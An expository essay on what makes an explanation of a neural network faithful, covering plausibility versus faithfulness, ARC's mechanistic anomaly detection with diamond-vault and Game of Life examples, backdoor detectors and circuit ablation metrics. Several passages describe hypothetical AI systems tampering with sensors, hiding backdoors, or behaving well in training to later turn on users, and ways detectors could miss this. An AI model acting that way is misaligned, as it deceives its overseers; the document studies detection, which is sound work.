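# What counts as a faithful explanation of a neural network's output, and what it costs to compute

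## What is being explained, and what does "faithful" mean?

An explanation of a neural network's output is faithful if it correctly describes how the network produces that output. An explanation can sound sensible and even predict the network's answers correctly without being faithful, because the network may compute those answers in a different way. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, disagree about how to test for faithfulness. A smaller group of theorists studies how long a faithful explanation would be and how much computing time it would take.

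A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in a list of numbers, which may encode a photograph or a sentence, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies, adds and applies a simple fixed rule, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers the network multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the outputs are good, and after that they stay the same for every input. The numbers the layers produce along the way are the activations, which change with each input. Anyone who has the weights can look at every multiplication but still lacks an account of the computation that is short enough to follow.

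An explanation can address a single output (why did the network label this photograph "cat"?) or a behaviour (why does it label nearly all photographs of cats "cat"?). A behaviour is a regularity over many inputs, so it depends on the input distribution, which specifies which inputs occur and how often. A network with fixed weights may label 99% of daylight photographs correctly but perform very poorly on photographs taken at night.

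Theorists usually reduce a behaviour to one number. In *competing with sampling*, a post in the tradition of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that researches the theory of AI alignment, that number is the average output of a network Mθ, with architecture M and weights θ, which turns a string of n bits into a number. The average is taken over all inputs, each equally likely. A laptop can run all 256 inputs when n = 8, but no computer can run them all when n = 1,000, so the average has to be estimated. The explanation, written π, is whatever knowledge of the network's structure makes the estimate possible.

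We can also explain a network's behaviour by saying that training rewarded it. This is often true, but it would be equally true of any other network that had come through the same training, whatever its internal workings. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022; ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") calls this the teleological explanation and sets it aside. A network's weights determine what it does, so it should be possible to explain a behaviour from the weights and the input distribution alone. ARC calls this a mechanistic explanation.

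### Covariance and bits

The example in that post is a network that predicts what the sensors in a vault will show over the next hour. A camera points at a diamond, which sits on a pressure plate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the network predicts "diamond on camera" for 90% of inputs and "weight on plate" also for 90%. If the two predictions were independent, meaning that knowing one wouldn't help in guessing the other, they would occur together on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs. If they actually occur together on 88%, their covariance is 0.88 − 0.81 = 0.07. Dividing that by 0.09, the largest covariance possible here, gives a correlation of about 0.78, on a scale from −1 to 1.

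The gap matters most in rare cases. In this example, both sensors lose the diamond on 8% of inputs, while someone who knew both rates and assumed the failures were independent would expect 1%.

Covariance can be negative too. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) works through a circuit of logic gates whose last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE when at least one of its two inputs is true. If each input is true half the time and they are independent, the output is TRUE 75% of the time. If the inputs instead tend slightly to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125, they are both false less often, so the output is TRUE 78.125% of the time. Someone who hasn't noticed this tendency will estimate 75%, which is a reasonable first guess because ARC presumes independence until someone points out a structure that breaks it.

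The same circuit shows how to measure the length of an explanation. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Recording that the last gate is an OR and not an AND takes one bit, and recording the types of seven such gates takes seven. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, so a table of its output for all 256 input combinations takes 256 bits. The output is always TRUE, and stating that takes far fewer bits than the table. The number of bits a description needs is its description length. This depends on the code, so the code has to be fixed before counting. A good code uses fewer bits for likelier outcomes. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin flip takes one bit and an event that happens three times in four takes about 0.4.

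### Convincing, predictive, true

People want explanations to convince them, to let them predict what the network will do next, and to accurately describe its mechanism (the steps inside the network that produce the behaviour). An explanation can meet any one of these goals without meeting the others.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020; NLP is natural language processing) contains the standard statement of the difference between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers conflated them or did not say which one they were measuring. They describe a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who takes the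 explanation for the program's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because an unconvincing one would at least make the judge cautious.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text to show what its answer is based on. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the highlights that look sensible and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer. From this and similar cases, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People could tell whether an explanation matched the model only if they already understood the model.

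*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still uses the same pair of terms in nearly the same sense. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as a separate quality.

Prediction is harder to distinguish from truth, because successful prediction looks so much like evidence of truth. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) in effect define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. They ask a language model a question, such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and collect its answer and explanation. A second model then predicts the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation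 and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has provided 6 of the possible 20 percentage points, for a score of 30%. Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

To check what information the explanations carry, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the replacements scored between 28% and 33%, and the models' own explanations between 30% and 36%. The gap is consistent, at about 2 to 4 points in each family, and Mayne and colleagues stress it as a sign that models have some private knowledge of themselves. But the outside models had no access to the first model's activations and could only guess at its reasons, and their explanations improved prediction almost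 as much. Most of the gain in prediction therefore does not depend on access to the mechanism.

Using prediction to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without defending it, and it is false in general. One program can sort a list of names by swapping neighbours until none are out of order, and another by sorting each half and merging them, yet both produce the same sorted list. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds a problem specific to language models, whose outputs can differ between two runs on the same input. Taken literally, the assumption would then imply that a model does not have the same reasoning process as itself.

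The remaining sense of "faithful" is truth about the mechanism, which is what the word ought to mean and what most writers intend by it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, treats only this requirement as non-negotiable, so an explanation has to track the computation the model actually uses. Two further requirements are that a person can read the explanation and that it holds beyond the examples that suggested it. Both are in tension with the first; for example, a faithful account can be too big for anyone to understand.

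Nobody has a set of known correct explanations to check new ones against. Most definitions of faithfulness also remain informal, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out. It offers a stricter one, under which an explanation must predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone intervenes on the network. This is much more demanding than predicting the output alone. Sun calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions. The proxies can also give conflicting results. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that the explanations that need the fewest words deleted to flip a decision can do worst on a measure of how well the highlighted words support the decision by themselves. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which a standard score ranks the worse of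 two candidate mechanisms higher. A high score on any of these tests is some evidence of faithfulness but does not establish it.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so it will probably be wrong on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to stop looking for single counterexamples and ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs. That seems right, and it ties faithfulness to length, because how much an explanation leaves out depends partly on how many bits it may use.

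### The diamond and the camera

The vault example shows why this matters in practice. On ordinary nights, the network predicts that the camera will show the diamond. Suppose it does so using a detailed model of physics, in which the picture stays the same because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. One night, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, or feeds the camera a false picture. The network is accurate enough to account for the tampering, so it still predicts that the camera will show a diamond.

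On the night of the theft, the network makes the same prediction as on an ordinary night. The prediction is correct because the camera will show a diamond, so the network's error rate doesn't change. The explanation "the diamond is still there, so the camera shows it" is equally plausible on both nights and gives the right output each time. It fails only as an account of the mechanism, because on the night of the theft the network reaches its prediction by modelling a thief rather than a diamond that stays where it is.

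ARC extends the example to a fake that matches the original diamond atom for atom. Even then, the usual explanation doesn't apply. A diamond normally keeps its shape because its atoms are stable under small disturbances, but here somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the arrangement looking untouched.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) includes a software version of this problem. A model reads short programs and predicts what certain checks will print. One check looks for the word "Diamond" in the text description of a vault. In some programs the diamond is gone, but the function that produces the description now returns "Diamond" anyway. The task is to get the model to report whether the diamond is really there, and the danger is that it learns to report whether all the checks pass instead.

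ARC's proposal combines explaining a behaviour with explaining a single output. It first finds an explanation π for the behaviour on data where nobody tampered with anything, then checks whether π still accounts for the output on each new input. It is hard to decide how finely to distinguish reasons. If the trusted data contains no attempted robberies, a guard stopping a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera, so the method might treat a good defence with the same suspicion as a forged picture. ARC's tentative remedy uses the pressure plate. When the diamond is safe, the camera and plate agree because of one common cause, whether or not a guard had to step in, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. In 2022 ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate notion of "explanation" on which to build any of this.

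Even if the method works, a faithful explanation accurately describes a network that may represent the vault incorrectly. If the network represents lasting objects in an odd way, a faithful explanation will reflect that.

The remedy with the two sensors assumes that an explanation must account for their agreement as well as for each reading alone. The first question is whether that assumption is right. If it is, does an explanation also have to follow the network's own steps, or is another route to the same numbers enough? When a language model writes out its reasons, do the words have to match the computation behind the answer? How should the bits an explanation uses be weighed against what it explains, and do penalties on complexity make explanations truer or only simpler? The remaining questions are how much computation a guaranteed explanation takes, whether an explanation can predict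 behaviour with less computation than running the network, and whether anyone can find an explanation with about as much computation as it took to train the network. The evidence on several of these questions is thin, so another question is what would settle them.

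## What does it mean to explain the correlations among a network's outputs?

Two networks can make each prediction equally often but work in completely different ways. The network in the vault example makes each of its two predictions for 90% of inputs and both together for 88%. A second network that made each prediction independently at random, with a 90% probability, would match the first network's rate for each sensor but make both predictions for only 81% of inputs. An explanation that accounts only for the two individual rates fits both networks equally well. It leaves out the diamond, which is reflected in these numbers only by the 7-percentage-point difference in how often the networks make both predictions.

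So an explanation has to account for correlations whenever we want to find something inside the network that affects several outputs. Correlations often matter even to someone who only cares about the camera, because the rate of a single output can depend on correlations between the steps that lead to it.

### The presumption of independence

To say that two outputs occur together surprisingly often, we need to know how often to expect it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out a default in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply the estimates, so P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B). For numerical quantities X and Y, we presume that the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y. We keep the estimate until someone points out a connection, then revise it. Christiano and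 colleagues credit an earlier post by the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in essentially this form.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold for about one x in 190. But a prime x (other than 2) is odd, so x + 2 is odd too and therefore twice as likely to be prime. Other dependencies lower the estimate. Together, all the known corrections raise it by about 30%, to roughly one in 145.

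The same reasoning can fail completely. Applied to x and x + 1, it again predicts one pair in 190, and infinitely many pairs in total with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair of neighbouring primes. A probability estimated this way accounts for chance in how the primes fall, but not for a connection that nobody has noticed yet.

A small logic circuit shows how correlations inside a computation affect a single output. The circuit has three inputs, and its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier AND gates does. If every gate's inputs were independent, each AND gate would output 1 with probability 3/8, so the circuit would output 1 with probability (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. But the two AND gates share an input, so they tend to have the same output, and the circuit outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible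 inputs, or 25%.

It's less clear what to presume when we know only some of the covariances. Take three quantities X, Y and Z, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose the covariance of X and Y and that of Y and Z are both 0.9, and we haven't worked out the covariance of X and Z. If we presume independence and fill in 0, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Filling in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead gives 0.42, and Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the right default here. They could not extend it to larger groups of quantities without an enormous increase in computing time. They also listed six properties that a good estimation method should have, and in 2022 they knew of no method with all six.

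Larger groups matter because three or more outputs can be correlated even when no two of them are. For example, tossing two fair coins gives three facts: how the first lands, how the second lands, and whether they differ. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. An explanation could account for every pairwise correlation among a network's outputs and still miss a rule like this one.

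We could also measure a correlation by running the network on many random inputs. Christiano and colleagues accept this as evidence but not as an explanation. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than any argument from presumed independence could be. But we would get the same evidence from a version of the circuit scrambled beyond understanding, so it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does. An argument that works forward from the circuit's structure might explain this. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't formally define the difference between sampling and this kind of argument. Banning randomness wouldn't separate the two, because we could still test the circuit on a fixed list of random-looking inputs.

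### Gliders

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. Every cell has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has three (Carlini, *Improved Logic Gates on Conway's Game of Life*). A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In empty space, the same pattern reappears every four steps, one cell further right and one cell further down.

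ARC has used the Game of Life as a toy version of the vault. In one example, scientists who don't know the rules watch two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive. The scientists notice that B often fires exactly 100 steps after A, and they guess that some object travels from one to the other. They call it a glider, without knowing that it consists of five cells. They then train a network to produce realistic sensor records. Suppose the trained network fills a large grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs each sensor's record. An explanation then has to show why B so often fires 100 steps after A in those outputs.

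Sensor A fires on 0.1% of timesteps, and so does sensor B. If they were independent, the pattern of A firing and B firing 100 steps later would occur on 0.001 × 0.001 of timesteps, or 0.0001%. It actually occurs on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The excess, 0.0099%, is the covariance. The correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, is only about 0.1, because B fires 100 steps after A only one time in ten.

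The simplest argument treats all cells as independent at every step. With 10% of cells alive, a cell has exactly two live neighbours about 14.9% of the time and exactly three about 3.3% of the time. Under the rules, 4.8% of cells should then be alive after one step, and repeating the calculation gives 0.7% after two. Real grids empty much more slowly. The argument leaves out the strong correlations between neighbouring cells after the first step, and the groups of live cells that settle into debris that lasts indefinitely.

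It also can't explain the pattern, because it treats A's cell and B's cell as independent and so predicts the product of their two rates. Even with the correct rates, that product is 0.0001%, which explains none of the excess.

A better argument describes a series of events: the five cells of a glider happen to be alive at the start, nothing gets in the glider's way, it crosses A, and 100 steps later it crosses B. The argument then gives each event a probability. For example, a given block of nine cells contains one particular glider shape with probability 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 7 in a million. We can multiply the cells' probabilities because the network fills each cell of the starting grid independently. After allowing for the different places where a glider could start and for obstacles in its path, the worked example gives about 0.004% per timestep.

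That is 0.0039 percentage points more than independence predicts. The actual excess is 0.0099 points, so the glider argument explains about 39% of the correlation. Some of the rest probably comes from gliders that form later, when other patterns collide, and a longer argument could include those.

This share is an imperfect score, since an argument that predicted 0.02% would explain about 200% of the correlation, which is worse than explaining all of it. Adding a true statement to an argument can also make its estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues give the example of three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1. We first estimate their sum as 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the original estimate was closer. Someone who chooses which true facts to mention can therefore push the estimate in either direction.

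### Why the correlation matters more than the frequency

Sometimes A and B fire 100 steps apart by coincidence. At the rates above, this happens on 0.0001% of timesteps, so about one A-then-B pattern in a hundred is a coincidence. These coincidences add to the frequency of the pattern but not to the correlation, which is the frequency minus the rate expected by chance.

Suppose the scientists wanted to explain 99.9% of the pattern's frequency. Gliders could account for at most 99%, so they would also have to include the explanation "A and B each fired by chance". But that explanation applies to any A-then-B pattern, including those that had nothing to do with a glider. If the scientists ask for 99.9% of the correlation instead, the explanation can leave out coincidences.

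The threshold also lets them exclude rare mechanisms. Suppose gliders produce 99.99% of the correlation and acorns, another small pattern of cells, produce the other 0.01%. Neither pattern is labeled in the network, and a full explanation would be a long series of deductions about cells. But an explanation must include gliders to pass the 99.9% threshold, and it can pass without including acorns. The scientists can also exclude machines built inside the grid to imitate a glider's effect on the sensors. Such machines are possible in the Game of Life, but they would appear in a random grid so rarely that they would produce very little of the correlation.

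### Does the explanation cover this case?

Suppose the network produces a new A-then-B pattern, and the scientists want to know whether a glider caused it. They can check whether the events described in the simple argument above took place. If the five cells appeared and nothing got in the way, a glider caused the pattern. A program could check this, so nobody would have to understand the argument.

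When there are several possible explanations, the proposal is for the scientists to consider every one that covers at least 99.9% of the correlation on trusted data, and to flag the new case if any of them fails to cover it. If an acorn caused the pattern, they flag it, because the explanation that includes only gliders passes the threshold but doesn't cover the case. If an ordinary glider caused it, they don't, because no explanation can reach 99.9% without including gliders.

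ARC calls the general problem mechanistic anomaly detection. Let f(x) be some property of the network's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted data. Given a new input x*, we ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted data. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a network may handle a normal-looking input in an unusual way, or an unusual-looking input in the usual way.

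One of ARC's suggested test problems shows why the sensors have to be considered together. Two separate gliders hit the two sensors, and by coincidence they arrive at the times a single glider would have. Each sensor fired because of a glider, so explaining either one alone would reveal nothing wrong. But the correlation was explained by a single glider travelling from one sensor to the other, which did not happen here.

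The test can be too cautious. Suppose an explanation may leave out one part in a billion of the behaviour, and the behaviour comes from a billion equally common mechanisms. Then an acceptable explanation can leave out any one of them, so the test would flag every case. ARC considers this manageable. Researchers could allow only smaller omissions, or have an AI system choose plans that succeed for a mix of reasons closer to the normal one.

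A correlation is a fact about many examples, so it is also unclear what a correlation on a single example could mean. The definition of covariance offers a partial answer. For each timestep, take the difference between A's reading and its average, and multiply it by the difference between B's reading 100 steps later and its average. The covariance is the average of these products. When both sensors fire, the product is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, so a single case does contribute to the correlation. However, the contribution is the same whether a glider set off both sensors or two unrelated patterns did. To tell these cases apart, we have to divide the contribution among the routes through the network that could have produced it. This looks possible for cumulant propagation, a way of tracking correlations through a computation, but nobody knows whether it is possible for heuristic explanations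 in general.

### Glider guns and common causes

A glider gun is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. Suppose one forms by chance in the network's grid and sends a stream of gliders across A and then B. Gliders still cause the resulting patterns, but in the original explanation, gliders formed from five cells that happened to be alive at the start. The gun's gliders form differently, so the test flags them as anomalies, even though the scientists wanted to detect gliders however they form.

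If the scientists had examples of glider guns, they could add them to their trusted data. But in the cases that matter most, they may not have examples they can trust. Perhaps glider guns only occur in worlds with advanced AI systems, which could just as easily fake the sensor readings.

Good outcomes often seem to happen for unusual reasons. Someone testing a new cancer drug wants the patient to survive for a new reason, because the usual treatments have failed, but wants the scans to look healthy for the usual reason, which is that the patient is healthy. David Matolcsi's post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* gives a more extreme example, in which a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take a diamond, and the AI system guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. If the trusted data contained no nanobots, it's unclear whether the diamond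 stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher whose objections ARC recommends to its readers, doubts that any line would count this case as normal and tampering with the cameras as abnormal. Matolcsi expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected them only in outlandish cases. Without a working algorithm, it's hard to say who is right.

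The proposed remedy is to look for the latest common cause of the two sensors' firing. A glider gun and a lucky arrangement of five cells are different beginnings, but both lead to a glider crossing A with a clear path to B, and from that point on the story is the same. To pick out this point, the scientists consider only explanations that do three things:

- They account for the correlation between A and B on the trusted data.
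- They account for A firing in the new case.
- They account for B firing in the new case.

If one of these explanations still fails to account for A and B firing together in the new case, the scientists flag the new case. In the glider gun example, an explanation has to include the step from "a glider crosses A with a clear path" to "B fires 100 steps later" to account for the correlation on trusted data. To account for B firing in the new case, it has to include the fact that a glider crossed A with a clear path. Together, these account for A and B firing together, so the scientists don't flag the case. If two unrelated gliders hit the sensors, an explanation can account for each firing separately without linking them, so the scientists flag the case.

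A thief who tampers with both the camera and the pressure plate is harder to deal with, because the thief is also a common cause of the two readings. ARC's answer relies on the fact that a cause can't produce a correlation unless it varies. On the trusted data, the diamond is sometimes safe and sometimes not, and the camera and the plate change together as a result. Any explanation of their correlation has to include the diamond's effect on both. It can also include the fact that tampering makes each reading look right, while leaving out the claim that variation in tampering makes the two agree, because that variation contributed almost nothing to the correlation on the trusted data. On the night of the theft, such an explanation accounts for each reading but not for their agreement. Whether this would work depends on the details of how explanations divide up an effect, and ARC had mostly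 set the question aside until it knew those details.

The choice of common cause can have odd consequences. Suppose we want an AI system to put a strawberry on a plate. We know strawberries by observations that go together, such as the shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour. Under this approach, a plan succeeds if the system's model of the world predicts all of these observations for the normal reason, which might be that the model starts out with strawberries among the things in the world, or that real strawberries share an evolutionary history. An atom-for-atom copy would then not count as a strawberry, since its properties go together because somebody copied them. Similarly, an AI system asked to move a person across town would fail if it killed them and put a perfect copy at the destination. Some people would accept the copy in both cases, and for them the approach has picked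 out the wrong thing, even if it describes the mechanism correctly.

Matolcsi describes another idea from ARC for recognising tampering, which is that half-finished tampering tends to produce inconsistent sensor readings. If we delete half of the actions in an honest plan to protect the diamond, the robber may steal it, but the sensors will still agree that it is gone. If we delete half of the actions in a plan to fake the readings, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault. We could therefore remove parts of a plan and check whether the predicted readings ever contradict each other. Matolcsi likes the idea but points out several ways it could fail. An AI system could hire people to do the tampering, so that removing part of its plan would leave either all of the tampering or none of it. And if a robber attacks every camera while an honest AI system defends them, removing half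 of the defence would also produce contradictory readings, so the honest plan would look like tampering.

### How finely can an explanation be divided?

All of these tests let us leave parts out of an explanation, and someone could abuse that. For any new input, we can find a property that is true of it but very rare in the trusted data, such as a particular combination of live and dead cells far from either sensor. We can then split the glider argument into one part for inputs that have the property and one for inputs that don't. The second part alone still explains nearly all of the correlation on the trusted data, so it passes the threshold, but it doesn't cover the new input. Because this works for every new input, the scientists would end up flagging them all.

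This is worse than the glider gun problem, because a detector that flags everything provides no information. Ordinary proofs allow this kind of splitting. We can prove a result separately for the cases where some property holds and where it doesn't, even if the property is irrelevant to the proof. One possible remedy is to consider only the simplest explanations, which raises the question of how a preference for simplicity affects their accuracy. ARC instead hoped that the right definition of a heuristic explanation, which doesn't exist yet, would rule out arbitrary splits, so that choosing parts of an explanation would be like choosing terms from a sum.

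Dividing explanations too coarsely is also a problem. Suppose an AI system behaves well during training only because this will help it gain power later, and then it turns on its users. Matolcsi argues that, in a broad sense, it does both for the same reason, since each is the most useful step towards power at the time. ARC hopes the two differ in what makes the system's answers vary. During training, its decision to answer honestly stays the same and its answers vary with the facts, but when it turns on its users, they vary with its strategy. This is a good argument for explaining variation as well as typical behaviour, but it assumes that someone can separate the two sources of variation inside a real network.

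### Attribution in practice

In 2026, a researcher at ARC, speaking personally, wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for one. The researcher could not describe how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Some colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the problem aside while it worked on explaining why networks perform well.

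Other researchers have built detectors without first settling on a definition. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test theirs mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. For example, a backdoored image classifier might label any image with a small checkerboard in the corner as an aeroplane. Their method makes many copies of the network with slightly altered weights. For each copy, it records how much performance changes on each of a set of trusted inputs, and how strongly the copy still favours the network's original answer on a new input. If these measurements rise and fall together, the new answer probably depends on the same parts of the weights as the trusted ones. Otherwise, the method flags the new input.

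This gives one workable meaning to a correlation on a single example, because the input stays fixed while the weights vary. It also addresses a complaint in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a popular family of methods for decomposing networks can identify which features are active but not which mechanisms are, since the mechanisms are in the weights. The method of Keenan and colleagues averaged 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on a rating of backdoor defences across seven kinds of attack and four sets of images, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it ranked a backdoored input as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time.

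An earlier study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. It tested detectors on language models trained to behave differently under certain conditions. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks.

Backdoors may be an easy case. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to rely on changes to the weights that barely affect normal performance, since ordinary testing would otherwise reveal it. That is plausible for a trigger that somebody added to a network, but less so for the vault, where the network could use the same model of physics to predict a real diamond and a thief's fake, or for the AI system that turns on its users, where ARC expects both kinds of behaviour to involve the same parts of the network. Keenan and colleagues also report,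 as an advantage of the method, that it can pick out images unlike those in the trusted set, but a detector that does this may well flag the glider gun too.

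## Must an explanation follow the same steps as the network?

The backdoor detector that Keenan and colleagues built can detect whether two answers depend on the same parts of the weights, but it doesn't describe the steps between the weights and the answers. People disagree about whether an explanation must describe those steps. Some require only that it give the right outputs. Others want its steps to match causes and effects inside the network, at some chosen level of detail. ARC wants to deduce the behaviour from the weights, which doesn't require tracing any single run of the network.

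### Outputs, causes and deductions

Someone who only wants to know which patients a diagnostic network will misdiagnose needs an explanation that predicts those mistakes accurately, and may not care how it arrives at the predictions. But two mechanisms that always give the same output can respond differently when something interferes with them. Suppose someone exchanges two names in the list shortly before each of the sorting programs described earlier finishes. The program that swaps neighbours carries on until the list is in order, but the one that merges two sorted halves doesn't check the halves again, so its final list may be wrong.

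*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses changes made partway through a computation to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. Earlier philosophers proposed that a system implements an algorithm if we can pair up their states so that the steps of one line up with the steps of the other. Critics replied that this is too easy, because someone free to choose the pairing can match almost any system to almost any algorithm. The paper also requires the pairing to hold under these changes. If we change the network, run it and translate the result, we should get what the algorithm gives after the corresponding change. In symbols, τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into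 the algorithm's.

The example network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The algorithm checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, whether inputs 3 and 4 match, and then whether those two answers agree. Two units in the first hidden layer together encode the first answer, because their activations are equal exactly when inputs 1 and 2 are. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to any step in the algorithm. An explanation of this kind can therefore skip some of the network's steps, as long as the steps it includes have the right effects when we change them.

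Christiano has said that ARC's heuristic arguments have to show which activations are correlated, how, and why this leads to the predictions, rather than just assert that the predictor works. For example, the two AND gates in the earlier circuit share an input, and accounting for this corrects the estimate of how often the circuit outputs 1. This argument follows the circuit's structure, but it covers all eight inputs at once without running the circuit on any of them.

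ARC calls such arguments mechanistic, though a researcher there admits that ARC has no clear definition of the word. Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, we might want to know whether numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We score each number +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd count, and estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers chosen at random, which the rule allows, and find 520 even counts and 480 odd, for a total of +40. To estimate the average by sampling, we divide by 1,000 and get 0.04. For the mechanistic estimate, we presume that every unchecked number is as likely to be +1 as −1, so we divide the same total by 2³⁰ and get about 0.00000004.

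ARC adopted the rule because a deceptive network might behave well on every input that anyone samples. The rule also applies to a network's parts, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, we may not assume they are correlated in general. Most tests of causal explanations break this rule, because researchers intervene on a sample of inputs and assume the others would give similar results. But researchers can run these tests on real networks today.

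### Testing a circuit by removing the rest

Many causal explanations take the form of a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the network still produces the behaviour. Disabling a component by overwriting its activation is called ablation.

The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". It gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and we can measure its performance by subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

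f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the measure of performance and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the difference in logits is 3.0 for the full network, 0.5 with everything ablated, and 2.5 with only the circuit left intact. The score is then (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. A circuit with a difference of 4.0 would score 1.4, which is not better than 1. It favours "Mary" more strongly than the full network does, so it probably leaves out components that hold the answer back.

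The score depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Researchers can use zeros, the component's average activation over many sentences, or its activation on a different sentence, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Zeros remove all the information the component carries, while the other two methods keep information that is the same across sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next.

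In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much such choices matter. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same ablation method. The researchers who discovered the circuit for "Mary" had reported that it recovered 87% of the full network's difference in logits (on a simpler score that doesn't subtract m(∅)). They had described the circuit in terms of connections but ablated whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the same word positions, the median score was well over 100%. Other combinations gave scores below 0%. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from another sentence rather than from averages, and when ablation covered every word position.

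The score also depended on whether the differences in logits were averaged before or after computing the percentage. For example, if the full network's difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2, averaging first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. The original study averaged first, which gave lower scores. On a few sentences, the circuit's percentage was in the tens of thousands, presumably because the full network's difference was close to zero. So a circuit can match the network on average while matching it poorly on many individual sentences.

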